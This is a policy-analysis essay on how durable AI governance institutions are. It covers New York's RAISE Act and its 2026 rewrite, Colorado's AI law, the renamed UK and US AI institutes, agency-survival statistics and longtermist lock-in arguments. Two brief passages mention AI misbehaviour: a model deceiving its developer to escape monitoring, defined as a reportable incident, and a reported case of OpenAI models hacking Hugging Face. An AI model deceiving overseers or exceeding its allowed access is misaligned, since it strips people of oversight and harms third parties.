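New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version on 27 March 2025, and the Senate passed it 58 to 1 on 12 June, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025).

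The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as legislators passed it, prohibited a large developer from releasing or using a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", a ban that Biden's order had not contained. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or an AI system committing a serious crime without meaningful human involvement.

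The bill did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until 9 December, almost six months later. She signed it on 19 December after last-minute negotiations. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and reported a deal with the legislature to amend it. Gounardes announced a victory over millions of dollars in industry lobbying, although the deal would remove the ban from his bill.

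Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the entire original text and replaces it with one that largely follows California's law on frontier models.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer may not release or use them | No ban |
| Main companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
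| Size of harm that counts | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of assessments and results |
| Risks from a developer's internal use | No regular reports | Summary every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
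| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Both versions apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and both give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, but the second defines an incident much more narrowly. Under the first version, the theft of a model's parameters counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the second, unauthorised access to the parameters counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises, by which time a warning has little value.

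If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can still count as a safety incident even when no one is injured, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The second text is also stricter because large developers must follow the safety plans they publish or face a penalty.

### The new office in Albany's financial regulator

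Unlike the June 2025 bill, the amendment creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office will receive incident reports from developers and the public, along with the confidential summaries about internal use. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with it, listing their main owners and contacts, and renew the statement every two years. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without this statement. After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The attorney general must sue to obtain the larger penalties.

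The office cannot stop a release on the grounds that it considers the model dangerous. Its most useful power is probably writing rules, including new reporting requirements, without going back to the legislature. According to DWT, California's law gives its agency no comparably broad authority. The office will also charge large developers for its running costs, so it should depend less on yearly budget decisions than the US centre does.

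These powers take effect with the law on 1 January 2027, and the office must produce annual reports starting in January 2028. New York weakened the rule but gained an office that could later tighten parts of it.

### Time to rewrite a law

Both states left a long gap between passing a law and applying it, which gave opponents time to change it before companies had spent much on complying or anyone had relied on its protections. Pierson describes the reverse process, in which people adapt to a rule and so make it harder to abandon. Delay can also lead to more delay, because a company that expects a rewrite has good reason to put off hiring auditors or redesigning its software, and can then argue that it needs more time.

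Colorado's AI law could be changed before it took effect because legislators set its start date more than 20 months after the signing. They delayed it another five months when they could not agree on changes. The EU's high-risk duties could be postponed because they, too, were set to start long after the law passed.

New York's first text was to take effect only 90 days after signing, and the longer delay came with the amendment that rewrote it. Most of the bargaining took place in the six months before Hochul signed. Ninety days from her signature was 19 March 2026, eight days before she approved the amendment, so the original ban was apparently in force for about a week. Companies had no reason to reorganise around it because the deal to replace it was already public.

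A shorter delay might not have prevented the changes to either law. Polis could have vetoed a bill that took effect immediately, and Hochul used her veto power to get her changes. Companies also need time to prepare useful impact assessments. Regulators could use the delay to finish their guidance, but Colorado's new law lets them publish the rules on the day the rules apply.

Having to change a statute slowed opponents of Colorado's AI law. They needed two years and several attempts to replace it, and people affected by automated decisions kept their rights to notice, correction and human review.

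### Federal pressure on the two laws

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for preemption, meaning federal law would override state law.

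This pressure came too late to explain why either state reopened its law. Polis had asked for changes in May 2024, before Trump returned to office, and the New York bill was already with Hochul when Trump issued his order. The lawsuits may have made Colorado's legislators more willing to compromise in 2026, but the legislators had been trying to reach a deal for two years.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's 2024 act where the two conflict. Colorado Governor Jared Polis had signed a replacement for that act almost seven weeks earlier. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

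A federal statute would be a more serious threat, especially to New York. The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the three-year override in June's draft Great American AI Act, but it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act mostly covers risk transparency and incident reporting. Colorado's law falls more heavily on deployers, which the bill would leave to the states.

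Lori Trahan, who helped write the June draft, proposed a softer version on 19 November. Her "floor preemption" would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. New York's 72-hour deadline might survive under her proposal, depending on who decides which law is more protective.

Colorado's law faces a more immediate risk in court. DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's case could delay the new law too. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were still an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress, which begins two days after both state laws are due to take effect.

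## Whether speed, legal form or politics explains what was reversed

Colorado enacted its AI law in 37 days and Britain took about six months to found its institute, but each went roughly 15 months before its first reversal. The table compares them with the other main cases. Time to first reversal runs from launch, signature or entry into force to the day the first change became official.

| Case | Founding interval | Legal form and veto points | Money or staff | Time to first reversal | Kind of reversal | What survived |
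|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | 101 days | Executive order; none for a president | No separate figure | 448 days | Abolition | Chief AI officers, core safeguards, research service |
| UK institute | About 6 months | Ministerial decision; none outside the government | £100 million for the taskforce it grew from | 470 days | New name and remit | Team, chair, voluntary access to models |
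| US centre | 99 days | Departmental decision; none outside the government | $10 million a year | 481 days | New name and remit | Testing work, voluntary agreements |
| International network | 184 days | Voluntary agreement; none | No figure | Just over a year | New name, narrower purpose | All ten members |
| EU AI Office | 47 days from the deal on the Act | Commission decision, with powers set by the Act; none for reorganising the office | 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models | None so far | None | Everything, with added powers |
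| EU high-risk duties | Over 3 years | EU regulation; three institutions | No figure | Almost 2 years | Postponement, some loss of scope | Most duties, with later dates |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Just under 20 months | EU regulation; three institutions | Enforced by the AI Office | None so far | None | Duties, threshold, enforcement date |
| Colorado's law | 37 days | Statute; two chambers and the governor | $46,190 for the first year (2026 act) | About 15 months | Postponement, then repeal and replacement | Notice, correction of data, human review |
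| New York's law | About 9 months | Statute; two chambers and the governor | Fees from large developers (2026 text) | 98 days | Repeal and replacement, later start | 72-hour incident reports, computing threshold |

The table is missing too many funding figures to test whether funding explains the reversals. The only fair comparison is between the British institute and the American centre, which had far less money. Their governments recast both bodies at nearly the same age.

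### Haste

Speed alone does not explain the reversals. The AI Office, one of the bodies founded most quickly, has only gained powers, while New York's legislators and governor spent nine months on a text that lasted 98 days. The EU spent more than three years on its duties for high-risk systems and then postponed them before they took effect, but it has not changed the computing threshold that negotiators settled in the last weeks of 2023.

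The ages at first reversal are also similar. Biden's order, the British institute and the American centre were all between 448 and 481 days old, and the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act 475 days after it entered into force. Some of this is luck, because the American election calendar set the date of the revocation. The similarity also depends on the start dates chosen, since counting the US centre from its first announcement would add 99 days. Still, how long each took to set up, from three months to more than three years, made little difference to when someone first moved to change it.

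Haste probably indirectly affected what was reversed, by influencing which legal forms governments chose. A prime minister who wants a testing team within six months will rarely wait for a statute. Colorado did pass a statute quickly, but set it to take effect more than 20 months later, which left time to amend it.

Governments can also save time by giving the job to an existing body. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. Four in five of the bodies they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. A government is unlikely to close a long-standing regulator over its AI work, though it could quietly drop that work. The study describes the bodies as they stood on 30 July 2026, so it cannot show whether AI tasks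 last longer in old bodies than in new ones.

### Legal form

Legal form affects how long a reversal takes once someone in power wants one. Trump revoked Biden's executive order with one signature on his first day in office, and officials in London and Washington recast their institutes by announcing the change. Legislation took longer to change. The EU needed 247 days to turn a proposed amendment into law, even though all three institutions wanted a delay, and critics of Colorado's law needed two years and several attempts to replace it.

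Legal form explains much less about which rules people wanted to reverse. Biden's order required companies to report their largest models and agencies to appoint chief AI officers, but only the requirement for chief AI officers survived. The EU's high-risk duties and its rules for general-purpose models are in the same regulation, but legislators postponed only the high-risk duties. Britain's institute is still running, although no statute established it. New York's legislature passed a ban on dangerous releases that was apparently in force for about a week.

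Counting veto points also leaves out who holds them. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen focus on whether defenders of the existing rules can block a change. They add that a body's power to do this varies by field. An independent central bank, for example, may be able to stop a change to financial institutions but not to welfare. In Colorado and New York, the governors held a veto and wanted weaker laws, so the veto helped the critics. A governor who liked the original texts could have used the same power to protect them.

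Recent research on AI governance offers only indirect tests of legal design. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates six arrangements, including the AI Act and the UK institute, on six questions from political theory. Its tentative conclusion is that good institutional design improves resilience and the power to correct an AI system more than it improves legitimacy. But one person made all the ratings, and the study does not follow the arrangements over time. The ratings cover how well the arrangements would cope with stress, not whether a minister would rename them.

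The cases in the table may also overrepresent strong legal forms. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they mapped were in binding law. If legal form affects the speed of reversal elsewhere as it did in these cases, governments could change most of those provisions quickly.

### Elections and the public mood

A change of government fits the US federal cases best. Trump revoked Biden's order on inauguration day, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, recast the US institute 134 days later. It fits Britain less well, because Labour won in July 2024 but kept the Conservatives' name for the British institute for seven months. It does not fit Colorado or New York, where Governors Polis and Hochul each signed a law and later signed its replacement.

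Even in Washington, the push to drop the word "safety" began before the new government took office. After the British renaming, Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that Jay Obernolte had introduced a bill in late 2024 to call the American institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Obernolte later sponsored the main bill to establish the centre in law, so his dislike of the old name did not mean he wanted to abolish the organisation.

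Observers disagree about whether the changes in different countries had a common cause. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, interprets Britain's change as an alignment with new American priorities. *Position* (2026), a paper on checking claims about AI safety, attributes each renaming and new summit title to a separate cause, but it also describes a common move away from making pre-release testing for catastrophic risks the main public theme.

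The international network provides the best evidence of American and British influence. Rachovitsa wrote on 18 November 2025 that the two governments had proposed renaming it, without success. The director of South Korea's institute responded to the tensions over the new policies by saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". A few weeks later the network dropped "safety" from its name. The US had stayed out of the second and third joint testing exercises, which gave the other members a motive to accommodate it.

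Elections cannot explain why interest in testing rose again in 2026, because the American president was the same. In June, Trump signed the order on voluntary government review of new models, and the House science committee unanimously backed a statute for the centre. OpenAI confirmed only in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, so that accident cannot have started the change.

Politics may have strengthened AI governance, particularly in Britain, where Labour was still in office under a new prime minister. On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told a committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In the Cabinet Office's announcement of 12 October, Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. Officials were also planning for a major incident involving AI agents,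 which they thought could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

One can find a "public mood" to explain almost any decision after the fact. A stricter version of this explanation would predict that testing bodies gain money and authority when worry about AI grows. The British institute did get more attention and new tasks in 2026. But the American centre became weaker even though more people in Washington wanted AI tested. It lost two directors and stopped publishing its evaluations, while its budget stayed at $10 million.

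Politics therefore best explains whether and when governments wanted a change, and legal form explains how long the change took. Neither explains why ministers who could have closed the institutes kept them.

### Why governments kept the institutes they renamed

Mahoney and Thelen's theory of gradual change, which builds on earlier work by Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen, predicts that opponents will replace strict rules (displacement) and convert loose ones to new purposes when defenders cannot block change. When defenders can block it, opponents will add new rules to strict ones (layering), while loose ones will drift as circumstances change.

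The theory does fairly well on the AI cases.

| Case | Could defenders block change? | Discretion | Predicted change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty | No | Little | Displacement | Abolition; a voluntary scheme followed 16 months later |
| UK and US institutes | No | A lot | Conversion | Recasting |
| EU high-risk duties | Yes | Little | Layering | Postponement, with new bans added |
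| EU computing threshold | Yes | A lot, over when to revise it | Drift | Same number while training runs grow |
| Colorado's and New York's laws | On paper | Some | Layering or drift | Repeal and replacement |

The two state laws are the cases the theory clearly gets wrong, at least if a statute gives its defenders a strong veto. Displacement is less surprising if the defenders could not overcome a hostile governor. The other ratings are also debatable, and a postponement is not really layering. The theory was also meant for changes that build up over years or decades, but Lutnick changed the American institute's direction in a day.

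Mahoney and Thelen's opening example is the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted from the start to abolish it and had repeated chances to do so. Governments of different parties instead reduced its powers and changed its membership. By 2006 the Lords had become a significant defender of civil liberties, which few people in 1900 would have expected.

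The AI institutes were more immediately useful to the officials who took them over. Commerce Secretary Lutnick inherited people who could test models, agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a leading place in the international network. Closing the institute would have saved about $10 million a year but lost these advantages, and he could redirect it with a press release. Mahoney and Thelen use the term "opportunists" for people who have no firm wish to preserve or destroy an institution and exploit whatever it offers. The term fits Lutnick, who complained about "regulations" and then assigned the institute to oppose foreign ones.

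The American renaming supports this account, because officials apparently wanted to keep the institute before they had settled on its new name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May, five days before Lutnick's announcement, that the administration planned to keep "safety" in the title. An early draft of the press release gave the organisation largely the same responsibilities as before, including its international work.

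The parts that Trump's officials abolished had less to offer them. The homeland security department's advisory board supplied outside advice, which new officials could get from people they had chosen. The reporting duty gave the government information, but it also burdened companies that the president had promised to free. Two examples do not prove much, but they fit the idea that a body's usefulness protects it better than its legal form does.

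Weakness may also protect institutes. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample had no power to act on its findings. A new government can keep such a body without upsetting companies, though the body may then have no effect on what anyone does.

Conversion can also make a body stronger. Mahoney and Thelen describe how Congress deliberately made the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak in 1964. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law so broadly that the US gained one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. The EU's AI Office could try a similar approach, because it has vaguely worded duties to interpret and powers to enforce them. The British and American institutes have no such law to interpret broadly.

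Capoccia, in a reply to theories of gradual change, stresses that people who control the timing of reform can delay or prevent it. Even widely supported changes that would strengthen a body can make little progress until these people act. British ministers decide when a bill on the institute's powers reaches Parliament, leaders in the US House decide when members vote on the statute for the American centre, and the Commission decides when to change the computing threshold.

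### Which parts lasted longest

An institute's leaders, name, remit, skills and agreements can change at different speeds, so asking only whether it survived can miss much of what changed. Leaders changed fastest in the US, where the centre lost one director within days and the next after three months. The British institute also had new directors by late 2026. In September it gained a vice-chair, Jade Leung, who was also to advise the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

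Names lasted somewhat longer. The British team had four names in just under two years, counting its time as a taskforce, and has kept the fourth since February 2025. The American centre kept each of its first two names for about 16 months.

The US centre has been renamed since June 2025, but the remit it received that month is largely unchanged. SSTI reproduced the original list of tasks, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the current one. The main differences are that "AI" has become "SI" and that the list now refers to NIST staff instead of a particular NIST laboratory. The first task is still to develop guidelines for measuring and improving security. The centre also still makes voluntary agreements with developers and represents the US against foreign regulation.

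The vocabulary of both organisations also changed. Rachovitsa observed that the British institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material. NIST told scientists working with the American centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Rachovitsa concludes that both organisations now deal only with security risks. That conclusion is too strong for the British institute, whose directors warned the prime minister in November 2026 that people might lose control of AI systems.

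An institute loses skills when staff leave, and keeping staff is difficult when companies pay more. Its methods are more likely to last once other organisations have them. Non-profits around the world have adopted the British institute's testing tools, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report, and would still have them if a minister closed the institute.

Testing agreements have lasted, at least formally. The US institute began its partnership with Scale AI in February 2025 and had changed its name twice since then when FedScoop reported the partnership's first benchmark in October 2026. But access can stop while an agreement remains in place, as the British institute found in September 2026.

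Numerical thresholds have lasted best. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations disappeared from federal policy with his order, but New York used the same figure in both versions of its law, and California uses it too. The EU's threshold of 10^25 has also lasted, though partly because the Commission has put off updating it. A legislature can copy a number without setting up the institution that first used it. Companies can plan around a fixed figure, and anyone who wants a different one has to persuade others to accept it.

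Contested definitions did less well. Colorado dropped its separate duty to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", a term xAI had argued in court was too vague. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model remains in force but has not spread far into other countries' binding law. In the study by Schwab and colleagues, three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Definitions were more common in guidance and strategies, where they have the fewest legal consequences.

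## How much three years of evidence can show about lasting entrenchment

The British and American institutes were three years old in November 2026, which is young for a public body. Whether their early changes help predict what happens to them later depends partly on how long agencies usually last, which political scientists have disagreed about for half a century.

### How long ordinary agencies last

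Herbert Kaufman, an American political scientist, made the best-known early count of how many government agencies survive in 1976. He found that only 27 of the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 no longer existed in 1973. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, put this at 15 per cent of the 1923 group.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found nearly the opposite. Of 426 agencies the federal government created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had been terminated by the end of 1997. The article gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

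Much of the gap comes from the samples. Kaufman counted only agencies that existed in either of two years, so he missed any that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943. Many of the agencies he counted performed core functions of the state, which governments seldom drop. Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". Lewis followed every agency from its founding, including those that closed within a few years.

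The New Deal agencies are a closer match for the AI bodies because the government founded them in a hurry, in response to the Depression. Boin and colleagues traced 63 that dated from 1933 to 1936. Nineteen lasted five years or less, 20 lasted at least fifty, and few ended near the middle of that range. A Democratic president and Congress abolished 83 per cent of those that ended, so a change of party was not usually the reason.

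The risk also changes with an agency's age. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) reanalysed the post-1946 data to estimate the hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. According to an older theory, this chance is highest at birth and falls as the agency wins allies. Under theories of agency design, it should rise with age, because the coalition that protects a new agency gradually breaks up.

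Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third pattern, in which the risk of closure starts low, rises as bad news accumulates, and falls once the weak agencies have gone. They reasoned that politicians learn whether an agency works mainly from rare events such as scandals and failures, and wait for more evidence because closing an agency costs money and is practically irreversible. The data broadly fit this pattern, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. It falls at about five years in the raw estimates, somewhere between five and twelve in the fitted models, and at twelve in the article's conclusion. In the year-by-year estimates, the risk looks as high in the second year as in the fifth, and the evidence that it is lower in the first year is weak.

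| Study | Agencies | Share that had ended |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | In US executive departments in 1923 | About 15% by 1973 |
| Lewis | 426 founded from 1946 to 1997 | 59% by the end of 1997 |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of the same kind, without temporary bodies | 57% by the end of 1997 |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 founded from 1933 to 1936 | 75% by the end of 2007 |

Surviving three years is a mild success for the British and American institutes. If AI bodies behave like these agencies, the institutes are now at or near the ages of greatest risk and may stay there for several more years.

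### When a renamed agency counts as dead

The studies also define the end of an agency differently. Lewis counts an agency as ended if the government eliminates it with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all change. Carpenter and Lewis require a new name, new functions and a change in staff and organisation, as well as an entry in the federal government's list of terminated agencies. Boin and colleagues count an agency as ended if it merges or splits, but not if only its name and some of its functions change.

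*Organizational Demography*, a reference article on the births and deaths of public bodies, describes a much broader approach, in which researchers interested in political control may treat even a change of name as the end of an organisation's previous form. The article's example is the Dutch air traffic agency, which carried on after the government renamed it in 1998 to signal a more international outlook.

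Whether the British and American AI institutes have ended depends heavily on the definition used. The British institute received a new name and remit in February 2025, and the American one did in June, but each stayed in the same parent organisation and kept much of its team. Neither has ended by the three narrower definitions, while by the broadest the British institute has ended once and the American one twice.

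Lewis's survival figures describe bodies that were mostly larger and more conventional than the AI institutes. The clearest termination among the American cases is the Homeland Security advisory board, but Lewis left advisory bodies out of the data. Lewis also excluded research institutions and any office too small to appear in the government's annual manual, so the American centre, a small unit inside a standards agency, might not have qualified.

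### Three renamings in 6.2 body-years

A body-year is one body existing for one year. Counting from the first week of November 2023 to early December 2026, the British and American institutes have each existed for about 3.1 years, which makes 6.2 body-years together. In that time governments renamed them three times, in February 2025, June 2025 and autumn 2026. The rate is

3 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 0.48 renamings per body per year,

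or about one every two years.

With so few events, the true underlying rate could be very different. The usual model for rare events is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the expected number of events is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

A 95 per cent interval excludes values of μ that would make the observed count too unlikely. The upper limit is 8.77, the μ at which three or fewer renamings would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the lower limit is 0.62, where three or more would be equally rare. Dividing both by 6.2 body-years gives a range of about 0.1 to 1.4 renamings a year. The record is therefore consistent with governments renaming such a body anywhere from once a decade to once every eight or nine months.

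Even this wide range is too narrow, because the three events were not independent. The US election of November 2024 brought in the commerce secretary who ordered the second renaming and the president whose new vocabulary caused the third. Some observers think the British change also followed American priorities. If all three had one cause, they count as one event, and the interval would run from 0.004 to 0.9 renamings a year. The low end means one renaming in about 245 years, which is implausible, but the data alone cannot exclude it.

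The estimate also depends on which bodies are included. The British and American institutes attract attention partly because governments renamed them, so a rate based on those two will be too high for institutes in general. A list of famous reversals includes too few survivors, the opposite of the problem with Kaufman's sample. Singapore's and Canada's institutes still had "safety" in their names in July 2026, and adding their roughly 3.9 body-years up to that date lowers the estimate from 0.48 to 0.30.

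### No abolitions in 12 body-years

No government has abolished any of the main AI institutes, but the record is too short to show that they are durable. The British and American bodies, the EU's AI Office and Japan's institute have operated for a combined total of about 12 years, and the true rate of abolition could be above zero even though none was abolished in that time.

Suppose the real rate is r abolitions per body per year. The probability of seeing none in 12 body-years is e^(−12r). The upper bound is the value of r that brings this probability down to 5 per cent:

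e^(−12r) = 0.05, so r = 3.0 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.25.

Any rate up to about 25 per cent a year is therefore compatible with the record at this level of confidence. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three because, when no events are observed, the upper bound is about three divided by the amount of observation.

Three years of evidence on AI institutes cannot distinguish a termination rate of 3.9 per cent a year from one of 25 per cent. The lower rate is the average for ordinary American agencies, for which Lewis recorded 251 terminations in 6,477 agency-years. At that rate, a set of bodies would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through 12 body-years without a loss, and a single agency would have a 68 per cent chance of lasting a decade. At 25 per cent a year, the agency's chance of lasting a decade would be 8 per cent.

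Showing that AI bodies are at least as durable as ordinary agencies would take about 77 body-years without an abolition, or nearly eight years for ten institutes. The risks to each institute would also have to be independent, but one hostile government can threaten several bodies at once, directly or by cutting off their access to models. Another few years under the same governments would therefore provide less evidence than the same number of body-years under independent risks.

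### Whether early reversals show that mistakes are easy to correct

The renamings and postponements have an encouraging interpretation. The people who designed AI institutions in 2023 and 2024 had little experience to draw on and were bound to make some mistakes. Their successors then changed names, remits, deadlines and duties, mostly within two years and without much difficulty. If that continues, poor choices made in haste will not last long. Lewis drew a similar lesson from ordinary agencies. He wrote that their structure "may be more malleable than previously anticipated" and doubted that founders can protect them through clever design.

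But a rule that is easy to change is not always easy to correct. The American centre stopped publishing its evaluations as easily as a better-motivated official might have started publishing them. How easily a reversal can be undone also depends on its type. A minister could quickly restore the British institute's old name, but reopening a closed institute would be harder because its staff would have found other jobs. Carpenter and Lewis consider it virtually impossible to recreate the same agency after ending it. The most common changes so far are the ones a later government could most easily undo, so they provide little evidence about recovery from an abolition.

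#### Entrenchment that comes with age

The encouraging interpretation also assumes that reversal will be as easy in the twentieth year as it was in the second. Pierson's theory of path dependence predicts that it will get harder, and the agency data partly support this, since the hazard of termination falls after an early peak. But some of that fall may occur only because weak agencies are removed first and sturdier ones remain, so individual agencies may not have become any safer.

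Even long-established agencies can be abolished. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress closed the Bureau of Mines, which dated from the early twentieth century. The closure took three months, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs, according to Boin and colleagues. The same Congress ended the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised legislators on science and technology since 1972.

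Lewis found no reliable difference in termination risk between agencies with and without their own line in the federal budget, even though size and money ought to help, since a bigger agency has more people who would lose from its closure. The effect of a statute was clearer, roughly halving the risk compared with creation by executive action. Boin and colleagues found no significant effect of statutes among the New Deal bodies, though a sample of 63 could easily miss one. They also found that formal independence increased the risk for the first five or six years and reduced it afterwards. If that holds more widely, a feature that appears useless or harmful in a three-year record could still protect a body later.

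These studies track offices, not rules that bind companies. Compliance costs may be a stronger force in entrenching rules. If two developers have each spent €10 million setting up the evaluations a law requires, repealing the law would save them the running costs but not return the €10 million, and it would let a new competitor avoid that expense. They may therefore come to prefer the law. This mechanism has had little time to work in the EU, where the duties for general-purpose models had applied for only 16 months by December 2026 and legislators postponed the high-risk duties before companies had to comply.

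#### Bodies that nobody created

Studies of how long agencies survive begin at each agency's founding, so they leave out agencies that governments considered but never set up. The lack of an agency can also last a long time, because officials arrange their work around it, companies plan on it, and nobody's job depends on creating one.

Britain still has no statute for its institute, although Labour promised one before taking office. New York has dropped its ban on dangerous releases, and the US has not replaced Biden's reporting duty with another compulsory one. If these gaps remain in 2040, they will look like entrenchment of the position before 2023, when developers decided for themselves when a model was ready, even though the last two now look like proof that AI rules are easy to undo. Three years is too short to tell a delay from a lasting refusal, but because a lasting refusal is possible,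 a high rate of reversal does not by itself show that AI governance is still open to change.

#### Habits that outlast offices

The work of American agencies often continues after the agencies close. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it moved the remaining functions to a new board in the Transportation Department. Lewis notes that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law provides for it. Counting agencies can therefore overstate how much has changed.

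Voluntary testing may be the most durable element of AI governance. British ministers adopted it in 2023, and it has lasted through three prime ministers and a change of party. American officials kept it under Biden and Trump, as the US centre went through three names. The main bill to put the centre into law would still let developers refuse testing. Because voluntary testing suits companies and costs governments little, it doesn't need an office to defend it.

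By the arithmetic above, though, this evidence is also weak. Finding no switch to compulsory testing in 6.2 body-years is compatible with a true rate of almost one switch every two years. EU law, by contrast, already requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. Voluntary testing could be settled practice in Britain and the US, or both could make testing compulsory after the next serious accident.

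### When longtermists expect institutions to harden

MacAskill and the other writers on lock-in have a period much longer than three years in mind, and they do not expect present institutions to be rigid already. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill answers the objection that almost nothing in history has stayed fixed. Past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot.

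The essay gives two groups of reasons why political change might stop in a similar way. First, advanced AI could remove three limits that have so far kept rulers from controlling the distant future: they die, they cannot fix the values of the next generation, and the institutions they leave behind drift from their purposes. Second, it could reduce the shocks that upset existing orders, by predicting disasters, preventing rebellions and eventually leaving nothing new to invent. The argument about institutions, including the idea of an AI-enforced constitution, comes largely from "AGI and Lock-in", by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman.

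On this account, institutions start to become hard to change when such technology arrives and someone uses it to hold on to power. The renaming of a testing institute in 2025 is then almost irrelevant. Institutions should be easy to change now whether they will become hard to change later, as MacAskill argues, or will always be changeable. Early reversals therefore give no reason to prefer either view.

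The definition of lock-in that MacAskill borrows from the three authors weakens the connection further. It concerns how uncertain the eventual outcome is, and that uncertainty can shrink even while institutions keep changing. MacAskill's example is whether the US or China becomes dominant after the creation of superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change dramatically in later centuries, but the contest would still have shaped the long-run future. Similarly, governments could repeatedly rename their institutes while the range of possible outcomes narrowed for reasons unrelated to the institutes.

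Present institutions matter more if a government can reach lock-in escape velocity, using each secure period to arrange a longer one. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to start this process. Suppose a regime tries to secure 10 years, then 20, 40, 80 and 160, with an 80 per cent chance of success each time. It has about a one in three chance of completing all five stages, which would take 310 years. To last indefinitely, the regime would need its chance of success to rise quickly towards certainty, and in MacAskill's account advanced AI makes that possible. None of the AI bodies founded since 2023 has enough power over its own future for even the first stage.

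The theory of lock-in has had little empirical testing. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, names lock-in as a weak point of that argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* and calls the original discussion "pretty hand-wavy". In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson agrees with most of MacAskill's book, including its call for more experiments with institutions, but disputes its treatment of lock-in.

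Someone who takes the theory seriously may welcome institutions that are easy to revise. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless legislators renew them. The precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the US to join. MacAskill cautions that these proposals have not been deeply vetted.

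The House bill on the American centre, with its five-year limit, would be a small example. However, expiry dates may do less than intended. The 11 of 63 New Deal bodies that had one lasted 22 years on average, compared with 30 for the rest, but Boin and colleagues found no statistically significant link between having an expiry date and a shorter life.
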